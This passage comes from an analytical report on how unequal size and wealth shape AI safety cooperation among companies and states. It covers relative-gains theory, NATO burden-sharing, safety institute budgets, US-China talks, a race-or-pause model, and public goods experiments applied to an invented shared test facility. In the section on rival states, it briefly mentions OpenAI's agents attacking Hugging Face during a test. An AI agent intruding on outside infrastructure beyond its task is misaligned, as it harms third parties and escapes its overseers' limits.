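Equal firms would each have done the research anyway, so sharing it saves each of them 100. In the unequal pair, the small firm sells too little to justify doing the whole project alone, and the large firm keeps the advantage to itself. The large firm would refuse to share even if the small firm paid the full cost, because it would then earn 1,344 instead of 1,400.

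This applies most directly to safety work that also improves products. A better method for making models follow instructions might be worth more to a leading company if its rivals lack it. A test that only detects dangerous behavior gives less advantage, so the leading company has less reason to keep it from a smaller rival. The large firm's refusal also depends on the smaller firm being a direct competitor, which a university or a nonprofit evaluator is not.

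Roberto Hernán, Pedro Marín and Georges Siotis (2003) studied European ventures and found that larger firms were more likely to take part, as were firms in concentrated industries and firms that had done joint research before. Together, the two studies suggest that a firm's size helps determine whether it joins ventures and that similarity in size helps determine its partners. The three-company talks fit both patterns, but three companies are far too few to confirm either.

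Regulators have some reason to worry that joint research among AI developers could lead to collusion. *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) found that direct competitors linked in large networks of joint ventures tended to collude in ways that harmed consumers, while ventures between firms that did not compete improved efficiency. A safety body that includes evaluators, universities and companies from other industries should therefore raise less antitrust concern than one that only the leading developers control.

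## What governments have done

States risk more than companies when they help a rival, because they may lose a war rather than customers. They are therefore a hard test of whether anyone will cooperate with a partner that gains more than they do. States also have better records than AI companies, because NATO members have reported their military spending for decades.

### When a state should fear a rival's larger gain

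Grieco argued that states refuse deals that favor their partners. Snidal replied in 1991, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, that this concern matters much less when there are more than two competitors.

An invented example shows one reason. Suppose Alder and Birch are now states, and exchanging safety research would give Alder a gain of 4 and Birch a gain of 6. Each state judges a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of its rivals. If they are the only two states, Alder refuses, because 4 − 6 is −2. If there is a third state that takes no part, Alder's rivals gain only 3 on average, so the deal is worth 1 to Alder and it accepts. With five states, three of them taking no part, the deal is worth 2.5 to Alder.

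This works only for exchanges that exclude outsiders. If Alder publishes its research and every rival gains 6, the rivals' average gain is 6 no matter how many there are. Two governments that each see the other as their only serious competitor are also still in the two-state case, even if many other countries exist.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced the concern about relative gains to the constraints states face, most importantly the threat of force, rather than to their preferences. Suppose two states each hold 40 and care only about what they end up with. An agreement would give the first state 4 and the second 6, and the second state's advantage would raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%. The winner would take the combined 90, and each side would lose 5 by fighting.

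After the agreement, the second state would hold 46 but expect 0.6 × 90 − 5 = 49 from attacking, so it would attack. The first state would then expect only 31, so it does better to refuse the agreement and keep its 40. If each side lost 10 by fighting instead of 5, the second state would expect only 44 from attacking. It would then keep the peace, and the first state could safely accept the agreement. In both cases, each state cares only about its own wealth.

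In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model left out other reasons to worry about relative gains. Snidal offered a further proof that did not depend on the disputed assumptions. A political scientist's blog essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), sides with Powell. It argues that a state's concern for relative gains is an outcome to explain, and that both camps had assumed their answer.

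The essay also argues that any good worth fighting over can be divided, so a better deal for one side is always worse for the other. This is true of territory or a fixed supply of chips, but less true of safety research, because both states benefit when an accident is prevented. Only the know-how that comes with the research can shift power between them.

Many of those involved believe a lead in AI could become a military advantage. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei warned in an essay that month that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

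*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise in which participants played governments and AI companies. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Players usually cooperated only when governments forced them to, and they often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators. The exercise probably exaggerates how readily a losing state would attack, because the players faced none of the consequences of a real war.

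### How voters weigh a rival's gain

Leaders may also worry about relative gains because their voters do. A survey experiment in August 2018, during the US-China trade war, tested this on 1,733 Americans recruited online. Some respondents read that removing import limits would benefit both Americans and the citizens of another country, either China or an unnamed "Country X". Half of these also read that the foreigners would gain significantly more. All respondents rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favor).

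Learning that the Chinese would gain more than America lowered support by 0.71 points (p = 0.0004). The drop was 0.29 points for Country X and was not quite significant (p = 0.083). America's own gain was the same in both versions, so respondents were reacting to the comparison, and they reacted more strongly when the partner was a rival.

Other respondents read about import limits that would help Americans and hurt foreigners. They liked the policy less when the foreigners' losses exceeded America's gains, by 0.57 points for China and 0.80 for Country X. If they had simply wanted to be ahead, they should have liked it more. Their written explanations also mentioned harm to others more often.

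These answers suggest that people resist deals that favor a rival but do not want to gain a lead by causing harm. The evidence on the first point is mixed. An earlier experiment by Mutz and Kim, with a national sample, found that Americans in general supported a trade policy as long as it created American jobs, regardless of its effect on the partner's jobs. Only some groups, such as people who believed that one country's job gains are another's losses, objected to a policy that helped both countries.

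*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which American trade barriers lowered support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. The researchers attribute part of the effect to direct reciprocity, a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular. This resembles conditional cooperation in public goods games, where people contribute if others do. American chip restrictions could therefore make safety cooperation less popular in China, even if that cooperation would benefit both countries.

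### Who pays in an alliance

Olson and Zeckhauser argued that an alliance's large members pay a disproportionate share of its costs, and they tested this on the 14 NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. They ranked the countries by the size of their economies and by the share of national income each spent on defense. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.49 and statistically significant. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, mostly for its colonial wars. Leaving Portugal out raises the correlation to about 0.73.

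Todd Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that the pattern had disappeared after 1966. They linked the change to NATO's strategy of flexible response, adopted in 1967, which relied less on the threat of immediate nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. The American nuclear threat protected every member at once, while a tank division mainly protects the country where it is stationed. As more of the benefit of defense spending went to the country paying for it, smaller members had more reason to fund their own forces.

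Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu found in 2014 that large NATO members had again begun to carry a disproportionate share of the burden in the 2000s, after the alliance admitted many small countries. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a member's exposure to danger has had more effect on its military spending. NATO estimates that in 2025 Poland spent about 4.5% of its national income on its military and the three Baltic states each spent between 3.4% and 4.0%, compared with 3.2% for the United States.

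The richest member of an alliance pays a disproportionate share when the shared good protects everyone equally, but does so much less reliably when members can buy protection for themselves. A published safety method is closer to the first kind of protection, like the nuclear threat of 1964, while a national institute that can test models for its own government is closer to the second, like a tank division.

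### Who pays for testing AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments with AI safety institutes agreed to connect them. The institutes first tested a model together that year. British, American and Singaporean experts led the exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so no company had to reveal an unreleased product to foreign officials.

Each institute uses its own staff and budget for joint testing, so national governments pay most of the cost. If large countries paid disproportionately, the American institute would have the biggest budget relative to its country's economy. The table uses the British and American budgets given earlier, Canada's pledge of C$50 million over five years, and approximate national incomes for 2025.

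| Country | Institute's budget per year | National income | Budget per $1 trillion of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 million | $30 trillion | $0.3 million |
| United Kingdom | $86 million | $4 trillion | $21 million |
| Canada | $7 million | $2.3 trillion | $3 million |

Relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends about 65 times as much on its AI safety institute as the United States does, and Canada spends about nine times as much. When the institutes first met as a network in November 2024, South Korea also pledged $7.2 million over four years for research on AI-generated content. The United States pledged $3.8 million for one year for such research through its foreign aid agency, which closed in 2025.

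These budgets do not show how much each institute spends on joint tests, and they leave out safety testing paid for by other American agencies and companies. Still, the difference between them is too large to fit a simple rule that the richest participant pays most. The American government may value the work less, or it may expect its companies to do it.

Countries with little compute also get private benefits from paying for testing, as Poland does from its tanks. Their officials learn about foreign models early, and a small country gains a role in decisions that the leading countries would otherwise make alone.

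Bringing researchers together costs even less. In 2025 Singapore convened researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus identified areas of mutual interest in which rivals gain little competitive advantage, and compared them to the safety information that competing aircraft makers share. A middle power can host such talks because neither country fears that it will win the AI race. It has much less influence over restraint, because a pause in a country with no leading developer would not slow the others.

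### Washington and Beijing on slowing down

The September 2026 calls for pacing sought restraint from the United States and, eventually, China, while Amodei also wanted to keep American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Asked about Amodei's essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve no one, ABC News reported. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a plan to contain China.

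China's minister of state security wrote that some countries use their accumulated advantages in AI to restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what safety cooperation would look like if the United States also denied China the most advanced compute.

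Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said the United States was at least a year ahead in AI and would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Both governments thus justified their positions by how they compared with their rivals. Trump did not say that the United States lacked the money to slow down or to share, and China complained that rules keep it behind. But these were public statements aimed at rivals and voters. Governments also act on the gap they believe exists, and Trump's estimate of the lead is longer than the four to ten months that Epoch AI's comparisons of open and closed models suggest.

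Neither the US nor China dismissed the dangers of AI entirely. Mint reports that China's cyberspace regulator updated its AI safety framework, which warns of larger cyberattacks and of technology escaping human control, though senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not called for slower development. The September summit produced a US–China dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

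In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China objected, but the two presidents met in Shenzhen three days after the restriction, and Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

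Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks, but thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). If Chan is right, the lead makes Trump more willing to discuss risks but less willing to share technology, because talks would do little to reduce the lead and sharing could reduce it a great deal.

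### A pause between a frontrunner and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models how the size of the gap between two states affects an agreement to pause. In the model, either state could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work, and each chooses to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which harms both states. Pausing removes that risk but slows a state down. If both pause, one of them still eventually wins, and the frontrunner remains the favorite.

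Winning safely is worth 1. In the version described here, the loser gets nothing. The cost of losing control, C, is measured on the same scale, so a C of 4 means that the disaster is four times as bad as victory is good. Let p be the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. With the researchers' main settings, their formulas give two conditions. The laggard is willing to pause alongside a pausing frontrunner if

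C ≥ 5.18 × p − 1,

and the frontrunner is willing to pause even while the laggard races if

C ≥ 19.7 × (1 − p) − 1.

As the gap grows, p rises, so the laggard becomes harder to persuade to pause and the frontrunner becomes easier. Suppose p is 88%. If both pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning. If it races while the frontrunner pauses, its chance rises to 38%, so it accepts the danger unless C is at least 3.6. If the frontrunner pauses alone, its chance falls from 88% to 62%, but it is certain not to cause a disaster itself, which is worth the loss if C is above 1.4.

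The table, calculated from the formulas, gives the values of C that lead to each stable outcome.

| Frontrunner's chance (p) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 95% | – | – | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

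When the states are evenly matched, a mutual pause is possible even if the harm from a disaster, C, is fairly low, but each state must trust the other not to race. When one is far ahead, the frontrunner pauses regardless and the laggard refuses to, so trust is no longer the problem. A mutual pause is easiest to guarantee when the gap is moderate. By these formulas, the lowest C at which it is the only stable outcome is about 3.1, when the frontrunner's chance of winning is about 79%.

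The laggard refuses to pause partly because it gets nothing if it loses. If the loser received 30% of the value of winning, the C needed to persuade a laggard with almost no chance of winning would fall from 4.2 to 2.6. A frontrunner that wants a pause could therefore promise to share the benefits of the technology, though this would work only if the laggard believed the promise.

A large lead makes the frontrunner more cautious here, unlike the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the only reward is final victory.

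Trump's position doesn't fit the moratorium model well. Under the model, a state that believes it is comfortably ahead and puts the risk at 15% should pause, but Trump claims a comfortable lead and refuses to. The most likely explanation is that he puts the risk far below 15%. The model assigns both states the same C and the same risk, and Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs about C among the extensions it needs. They cite opinion polls, expert statements and the founding of safety institutes as evidence that concern is rising, but most of that evidence comes from Western countries and none of it measures what the American or Chinese leadership believes.

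### What rival states share anyway

The incident channel is the clearest case of safety cooperation between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. If an American company's agents entered Chinese infrastructure during a test, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing could mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A warning through the channel would protect both countries.

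Concern about relative gains is also less likely to block warnings than research. Suppose a warning costs the sender 0.1 and brings each side 1. The sender shares it if its net gain of 0.9 is more than k, the weight it puts on its rival's gain, so even a k of 0.8 doesn't stop it. Research that costs the sender 1 and brings each side 1.3 stops being worthwhile to the sender once k passes 0.23. A warning also reveals little about how to build a better model, and it benefits the sender only if the rival receives it.

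The US and Chinese governments have also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This promise does not require either side to hand over technology, but neither can easily check whether the other is keeping it. The incident channel still has gaps. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

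Exchanging test methods would be riskier, because a good test for dangerous abilities can show a rival how to bring them out. The two countries can more safely share methods for checking whether a model obeys its overseers than methods for measuring how well it hacks.

Rivals have occasionally paid for each other's safety as well. In 1991 the US Congress authorized up to $400 million to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and dismantle its nuclear weapons, in a program named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The United States was far richer, which made the payments possible, and it paid because a stolen warhead could have reached an American city. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, after the gap in wealth had narrowed. By then it could afford the work itself and no longer wanted Americans at sensitive sites.

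## Dividing the costs among unequal partners

The United States could pay for Russia's nuclear security out of its own budget. Most shared safety projects need money from several partners of different sizes, and someone has to propose who pays what. A designer can work through five steps:

1. Find out what the project costs, what it is worth to each partner, and whether it fails below a minimum.
2. Compare payment rules by what each partner would pay, how much of its budget that would take, and whether it would come out ahead.
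3. Forecast what the partners would pay without a rule, to see whose payment is most in doubt.
4. Choose tools that could change that partner's behavior.
5. Decide who may join, and agree on the signs that would show the arrangement is failing.

Suppose Alder, Birch and a third invented laboratory, Cedar, have yearly safety budgets of $80 million, $50 million and $20 million. They want a joint test facility that costs $45 million and is useless until it is complete, which makes it a threshold project. Its tests would be worth $22.5 million to each laboratory, or 50 cents for every dollar spent on the facility.

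No laboratory would build the facility alone. Alder and Birch could build it without Cedar, but they would only break even, with costs and benefits of $45 million each. The project is therefore worth doing only if Cedar, the smallest partner, contributes.

### Comparing payment rules

The table shows four ways to raise the $45 million. Each cell gives the payment in millions of dollars, its share of the laboratory's budget, and the laboratory's net gain after receiving $22.5 million in benefits.

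| Rule | Alder (80) | Birch (50) | Cedar (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 15 (19%), gains 7.5 | 15 (30%), gains 7.5 | 15 (75%), gains 7.5 |
| Equal shares of budget | 24 (30%), loses 1.5 | 15 (30%), gains 7.5 | 6 (30%), gains 16.5 |
| Equal shares, but Alder pays at most 20 | 20 (25%), gains 2.5 | 17.9 (36%), gains 4.6 | 7.1 (36%), gains 15.4 |
| Relative wealth stays the same | 10.5 (13%), gains 12 | 15 (30%), gains 7.5 | 19.5 (98%), gains 3 |

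Equal amounts give every laboratory the same gain but leave Cedar only $5 million for the rest of its safety work. Equal shares solve that problem, but Alder then pays more than it gets back and would do better to refuse. The designer can cap Alder's payment, as in the third row, or give Alder something extra, such as more time at the facility.

The last row applies a formula from Falvey and colleagues, who worked out which payments would leave each participant's share of the total wealth unchanged. With θ for a partner's share of the combined budgets and β for the total return on each dollar (1.5 here), each of three partners must pay this fraction of the cost:

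θ + β × (1/3 − θ).

Alder has 53% of the money but would pay only 23% of the cost, while Cedar, with 13% of the money, would pay 43%. Under every other rule in the table, Alder's share of total wealth shrinks, even when all three pay the same amount. Falvey and colleagues conclude that rich players who contribute modestly may be more willing to redistribute than they appear. A laboratory that wants to protect its proportional lead could likewise see equal payments as a concession.

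### What people consider fair

Hariskos and colleagues asked 100 outside observers what rich and poor players should contribute to a public goods game, then compared the answers with the behavior of 192 students in Hamburg. The students played in groups of four with a marginal return of 0.4. The two who did best on an encoding task received 25 units and the other two 15 (weak inequality), or 30 and 10 (strong inequality). In each of 15 rounds, two players contributed first and the other two saw their contributions before deciding.

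The observers mostly thought that everyone should give the same share of their endowment, at both levels of inequality, and on average they put that share at about half. Their answers varied more when inequality was strong. The players, whose own money was at stake, disagreed. Under weak inequality, rich players who moved second tended to match the amounts that others had given, while poor players tended to match the shares of endowment given, so each group tended to follow the rule that cost it less.

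Under strong inequality, neither side followed a clear rule, and average contributions were 5.1 units instead of 9.0. Rich players gave 6.3 units when they had 30, but 10.2 when they had 25. Full cooperation would still have raised their 30 units to 32, so they were not avoiding a loss, but a gain of 2 may have seemed too small to risk contributing when others might not.

Alder's budget is 1.6 times Birch's, close to the weak inequality in this experiment, and four times Cedar's, which exceeds the strong inequality. Alder and Birch would probably argue over amounts and shares, while Alder and Cedar might have no common idea of a fair payment. An outside body with nothing at stake would probably propose equal shares. This is a useful starting point, but the experiment's observers never had to persuade a rich player to accept their answer.

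### Forecasting voluntary payments

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues measured contribution rates in groups whose endowments had the same ratio as these budgets, 80 to 50 to 20. The table shows what the three laboratories would contribute at those rates, in millions of dollars.

| Source of the rates | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups with 80, 50 or 20 tokens each | 41.0 | 24.9 | 8.8 | 74.8 |
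| Unequal groups with 80, 50 and 20 | 26.4 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 61.5 |
| Unequal groups with 32, 20 and 8 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 41.2 |
| Unequal groups with 128, 80 and 32 | 14.4 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 33.5 |
| All unequal groups together | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 46.0 |

At the rates from the 80/50/20 groups, the laboratories would pay about $61 million, compared with $75 million if each paid like a member of an equal group. Alder accounts for the whole shortfall because it would pay $14.6 million less, while Birch and Cedar together would pay $1.3 million more.

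The $61 million total is misleading as evidence that the partners would comfortably cover the facility. The other two unequal versions have the same ratio of endowments but give totals below $45 million, and all the unequal groups together give just enough. Groups with the same endowments also differed greatly. The standard deviation across the 80/50/20 groups was 30 percentage points, which in this example is $45 million, the full cost of the facility.

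The calculation illustrates a method and does not predict what companies will do. The players were students with pennies at stake, and their contributions earned steady returns, whereas the facility needs a minimum total contribution. The calculation is more useful for identifying which partner is most likely to hold back, and on that point it agrees with the experiments that Suchon and Théroude pooled.

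### Pledges and conditional commitments

The cheapest tool is a pledge, a public statement of what a partner intends to pay. Suppose Alder expects equal amounts and plans to pay $15 million, while Birch and Cedar expect equal shares and plan to pay $15 million and $6 million. The total of $36 million is $9 million too little. If the laboratories announce these plans before they sign any building contracts, they can settle the disagreement at no cost. But a pledge doesn't oblige anyone to pay, so it helps mainly when it comes from a trustworthy partner.

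A conditional commitment is stronger. Alder could sign a contract to pay $24 million if Birch pays $15 million and Cedar pays $6 million, with a refund if the total falls short. This would remove the risk of paying for a facility that never opens, but Alder would still lose $1.5 million under that rule.

None of the experiments described here tested such a contract. The nearest evidence is that players in the Hamburg experiment gave about 0.2 units more for each additional unit that the other three had given in the previous round, though this association may not be causal. Whether the rich or the poor went first had no consistent effect. Under weak inequality, average contributions were 9.9 units when the rich went first and 8.1 when the poor did. Under strong inequality, they were 4.8 and 5.5.

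Conditional pledges can also spread one partner's cut to the rest. If each laboratory promises to match the lowest share that anyone pays, and Birch cuts its share from 30% to 20%, the total falls from $45 million to $30 million. Conditions are safer when they apply only at the start, so that each partner owes a fixed amount once all have signed.

### Rewards for paying a larger share

Partners can also link what each one receives to what it paid. Falvey and colleagues tested a version based on a bank's bonus scheme from the 1920s, in which officers proposed one another's shares. They had 324 students in China play in groups of three. After five ordinary rounds, each player in most groups began dividing a third of the common return between the other two. Players couldn't allocate anything to themselves, so rewarding a generous player cost them nothing.

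When each unit contributed produced 2.2 units for the group, contributions approached 100% by the last round, compared with 17% in groups that kept dividing the return equally. Incomes also became more equal. But when each unit produced only 1.6, the richest players gave 62% of their endowments in the last round if they had three times as much as the poorest, and 39% if they had seven times as much. When each unit produced 1.2, they gave 6% and 24%, respectively. The poorest players gave more than 60% in every version, so the rewards again failed to motivate the richest partner.

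The facility returns $1.50 per dollar, which is in the range where the richest players held back. Its benefits can at least be divided, because they consist of test time. Suppose the three laboratories pay $24 million, $15 million and $6 million, the facility provides 900 hours worth $75,000 each, and each laboratory divides 300 of those hours between the other two.

| How the laboratories judge one another | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
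|---|---|---|---|
| By share of budget | 300 hours, loses $1.5m | 300 hours, gains $7.5m | 300 hours, gains $16.5m |
| By amount paid | 425 hours, gains $7.8m | 330 hours, gains $9.7m | 146 hours, gains $4.9m |

If the laboratories reward each other according to the amount each gives, all three end up better off. In the experiment, however, poor players rewarded others almost entirely according to the share each had given, so Cedar would probably give Alder fewer hours than this calculation assumes. The students also met new partners every round, while three permanent partners could trade favors.

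An outside allocator could avoid that problem. Cox and Stoddard's *Inequality and the Allocation of Collective Goods* (2023) examines a third party who divides a shared good among contributors with unequal endowments or abilities. Falvey and colleagues describe earlier work in which outside allocators, whose pay depended on the group's total contributions, generally gave more to those who contributed more, though a few did not. None of these ways of dividing a good suits a published safety method, because everyone can use it.

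### Changing places

Lange, Schmitz and Schwirplies (2021), in *Inequality, role reversal and cooperation in multiple group membership settings*, tested whether rich players would give more after being poor for a while. In their experiment, inequality made rich players give less to the global public good. Some of the 456 students played with equal endowments, and the rest had either 40 or 20 points. In one version, rich and poor players swapped endowments for five rounds and then swapped back.

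Rich players who stayed rich throughout the game cut their contributions to the global good by 9.7 percentage points between the first and third parts, while those who were poor in the second part cut theirs by 3.7 points. The 6-point difference was only weakly significant, but there was clearer evidence that the players who had been poor kept 8.3 points less for themselves. Swapping places had no significant effect on contributions across all players, partly because those who had briefly been rich tended to give slightly less afterwards.

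Six percentage points of Alder's budget would be $4.8 million, about a third of its forecast shortfall. But laboratories cannot swap budgets. They could instead send staff to work at one another's offices or take turns running the facility. Alder's engineers might then learn what it is like to test models with Cedar's resources. That would be a much weaker treatment than the experiment's, in which the decision-makers temporarily lost half of their own endowment.

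### Why later equality did not restore cooperation

Richer partners could instead give Cedar money or compute so that it can contribute more. Ramalingam and Stoddard (2020), in *Old habits die hard*, tested a transfer of this kind in groups of four with a marginal return of 0.4. Two players started with 20 tokens and two with 80. After 20 rounds, the researchers gave all four players 50 tokens each for another 20 rounds.

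They expected cooperation to improve, based on a theory of reciprocity in which people feel obliged to give as much as others do. With a marginal return of 0.4, a subgroup gains jointly from contributing only if it has at least three members (3 × 0.4 = 1.2), and any three players in these groups included a poor one. Poor players could give at most 20 tokens, so under this theory the rich were not obliged to give more than 20 either. Equal endowments raise this limit to 50.

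The table shows the groups' average contributions in each half of the experiment, from the fuller account in Ramalingam and Stoddard (2021), *Does reducing inequality increase cooperation?*

| Groups | First 20 rounds | Last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 108 of 200 tokens | 78 of 200 |
| Always unequal | 53 of 200 | 45 of 200 |
| Unequal, then 50 tokens each | 49 of 200 | 44 of 200 |
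| Unequal, then 80 tokens each | 44 of 200 | 66 of 320 |

Equalizing the endowments did not help. The formerly rich players gave about 21% of their tokens before and after the change, and the formerly poor players cut their rate from 40% to 24%, close to the rich players' rate. In the last row, the rich players lost nothing and still gave about 14 tokens each, as before, which is evidence against the possible explanation that they resented losing money. The players who received more money gave 19 tokens instead of 8, but this was a smaller share of what they had.

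The players had probably learned to expect little from one another, since they could see only the group's total contribution, which had been low for 20 rounds. Ramalingam and Stoddard did not ask the players what they expected, but found that their behavior fits the assumption that people expect others to go on as before. Under reciprocity theory, any common level of contributions can be stable, including a low one, so equality makes a better outcome possible but does not lead the group to it. The 2020 paper calls the result a "low-level cooperation trap".

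The experiment was small, with 10 groups that were always equal and 12 that became equal, and the always-equal groups started with unusually high contributions. The two sets of groups still differed clearly in the last 20 rounds (p = 0.01). In another version, contributions in groups that started equal and then became unequal fell to the level of unequal groups.

Removing inequality can be counterproductive when returns diminish. Ramalingam and Stoddard mention an earlier experiment in which removing a large inequality lowered contributions, as the theory of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian predicts.

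If Alder gave Cedar $30 million, all three laboratories would have $50 million. If they then contributed at the rate of the always-equal groups in the last 20 rounds (39%), they would together pay $58 million. If they contributed at the rate of the groups that became equal later (22%), they would pay only $33 million, too little for the facility. Transfers should therefore come early, before low payments have shaped expectations, or go directly towards Cedar's dues. Contributions rose briefly at the start of the second half in all versions of the experiment, so a relaunch may offer another chance. Ramalingam and Stoddard suggest testing whether transfers work better when everyone can see what each member gives.

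### Who gets to join

Who belongs to a group affects inequality as well as costs. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 336 people in groups of eight. Each person had an endowment of 75 or 25 units and a productivity of 1.7 or 1.3. They played a public goods game in pairs in each of 24 rounds. The researchers assigned partners in half of the groups, while players in the other half ranked the types of partner they wanted.

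Almost everyone initially wanted a partner who was both rich and productive. Players of that type mostly chose each other and were paired together in 73% of rounds. Players who were neither rich nor productive played with each other in 67% of rounds, although they ranked their own type first only 17% of the time.

| Result | Assigned partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings, rich and productive players | 34% | 52% |
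| Share of earnings, poor and unproductive players | 20% | 9% |
| Gini coefficient of earnings | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Cooperation remained steadier when people chose their partners, but total earnings were not significantly higher. Players could see a partner's type but not how that partner had treated others, so a poor player could not attract partners by building a reputation for cooperation. A small laboratory with a record of useful safety work might attract partners more easily.

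In the facility example, Alder and Birch have a financial reason to admit Cedar, because its contribution is their only source of profit. If they were rich enough to pay without it, or cared more about limiting Cedar's progress than about a few million dollars, they might leave it out. A facility shared only by the leaders would widen the gap that made cooperation difficult and would probably raise more antitrust concern. The founders could prevent this by publishing an admission rule, such as letting any developer join if it pays 30% of its safety budget, instead of inviting members one by one.

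### Signs that an arrangement is failing

The total collected can hide a failure for a long time, so the partners can agree in advance to look for more specific signs of it.

| Tool | How it can fail | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional dues | The richest partner pays but holds back what the dues do not measure | Alder's money arrives on time, but its engineers do not |
| Conditional commitments | Everyone waits for someone else | Deadlines pass and no promise has taken effect |
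| Pledges | Promises replace payments | The pledged total grows faster than the bank balance |
| Transfers | The recipient spends the money on itself | Cedar pays more dollars but a smaller share of its budget |
| Rewards | Partners trade favors, or the return is too low for the richest | Test hours stop following payments, or Alder's payments fall while Cedar's stay high |
| Changing places | Staff change their minds but the budget does not | Alder's returning engineers support the project, but its next payment is no larger |
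| Open membership | The leaders cooperate separately | Alder and Birch exchange results before the facility receives them |

The failure of proportional dues is the hardest to detect. Alder may care little about $24 million but a great deal about methods that could help Birch catch up. It can therefore pay its dues in full while withholding those methods, which are its most important contribution.

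To make this visible, the agreement could list contributions in kind alongside the money, such as two named engineers for six months, access to a particular model, and a deadline for handing over each new test after Alder first uses it internally. The partners would still need someone who can see which tests Alder uses internally. An outside evaluator with access like METR's at Anthropic could compare those tests with the ones the facility receives and report a delay without disclosing the methods.
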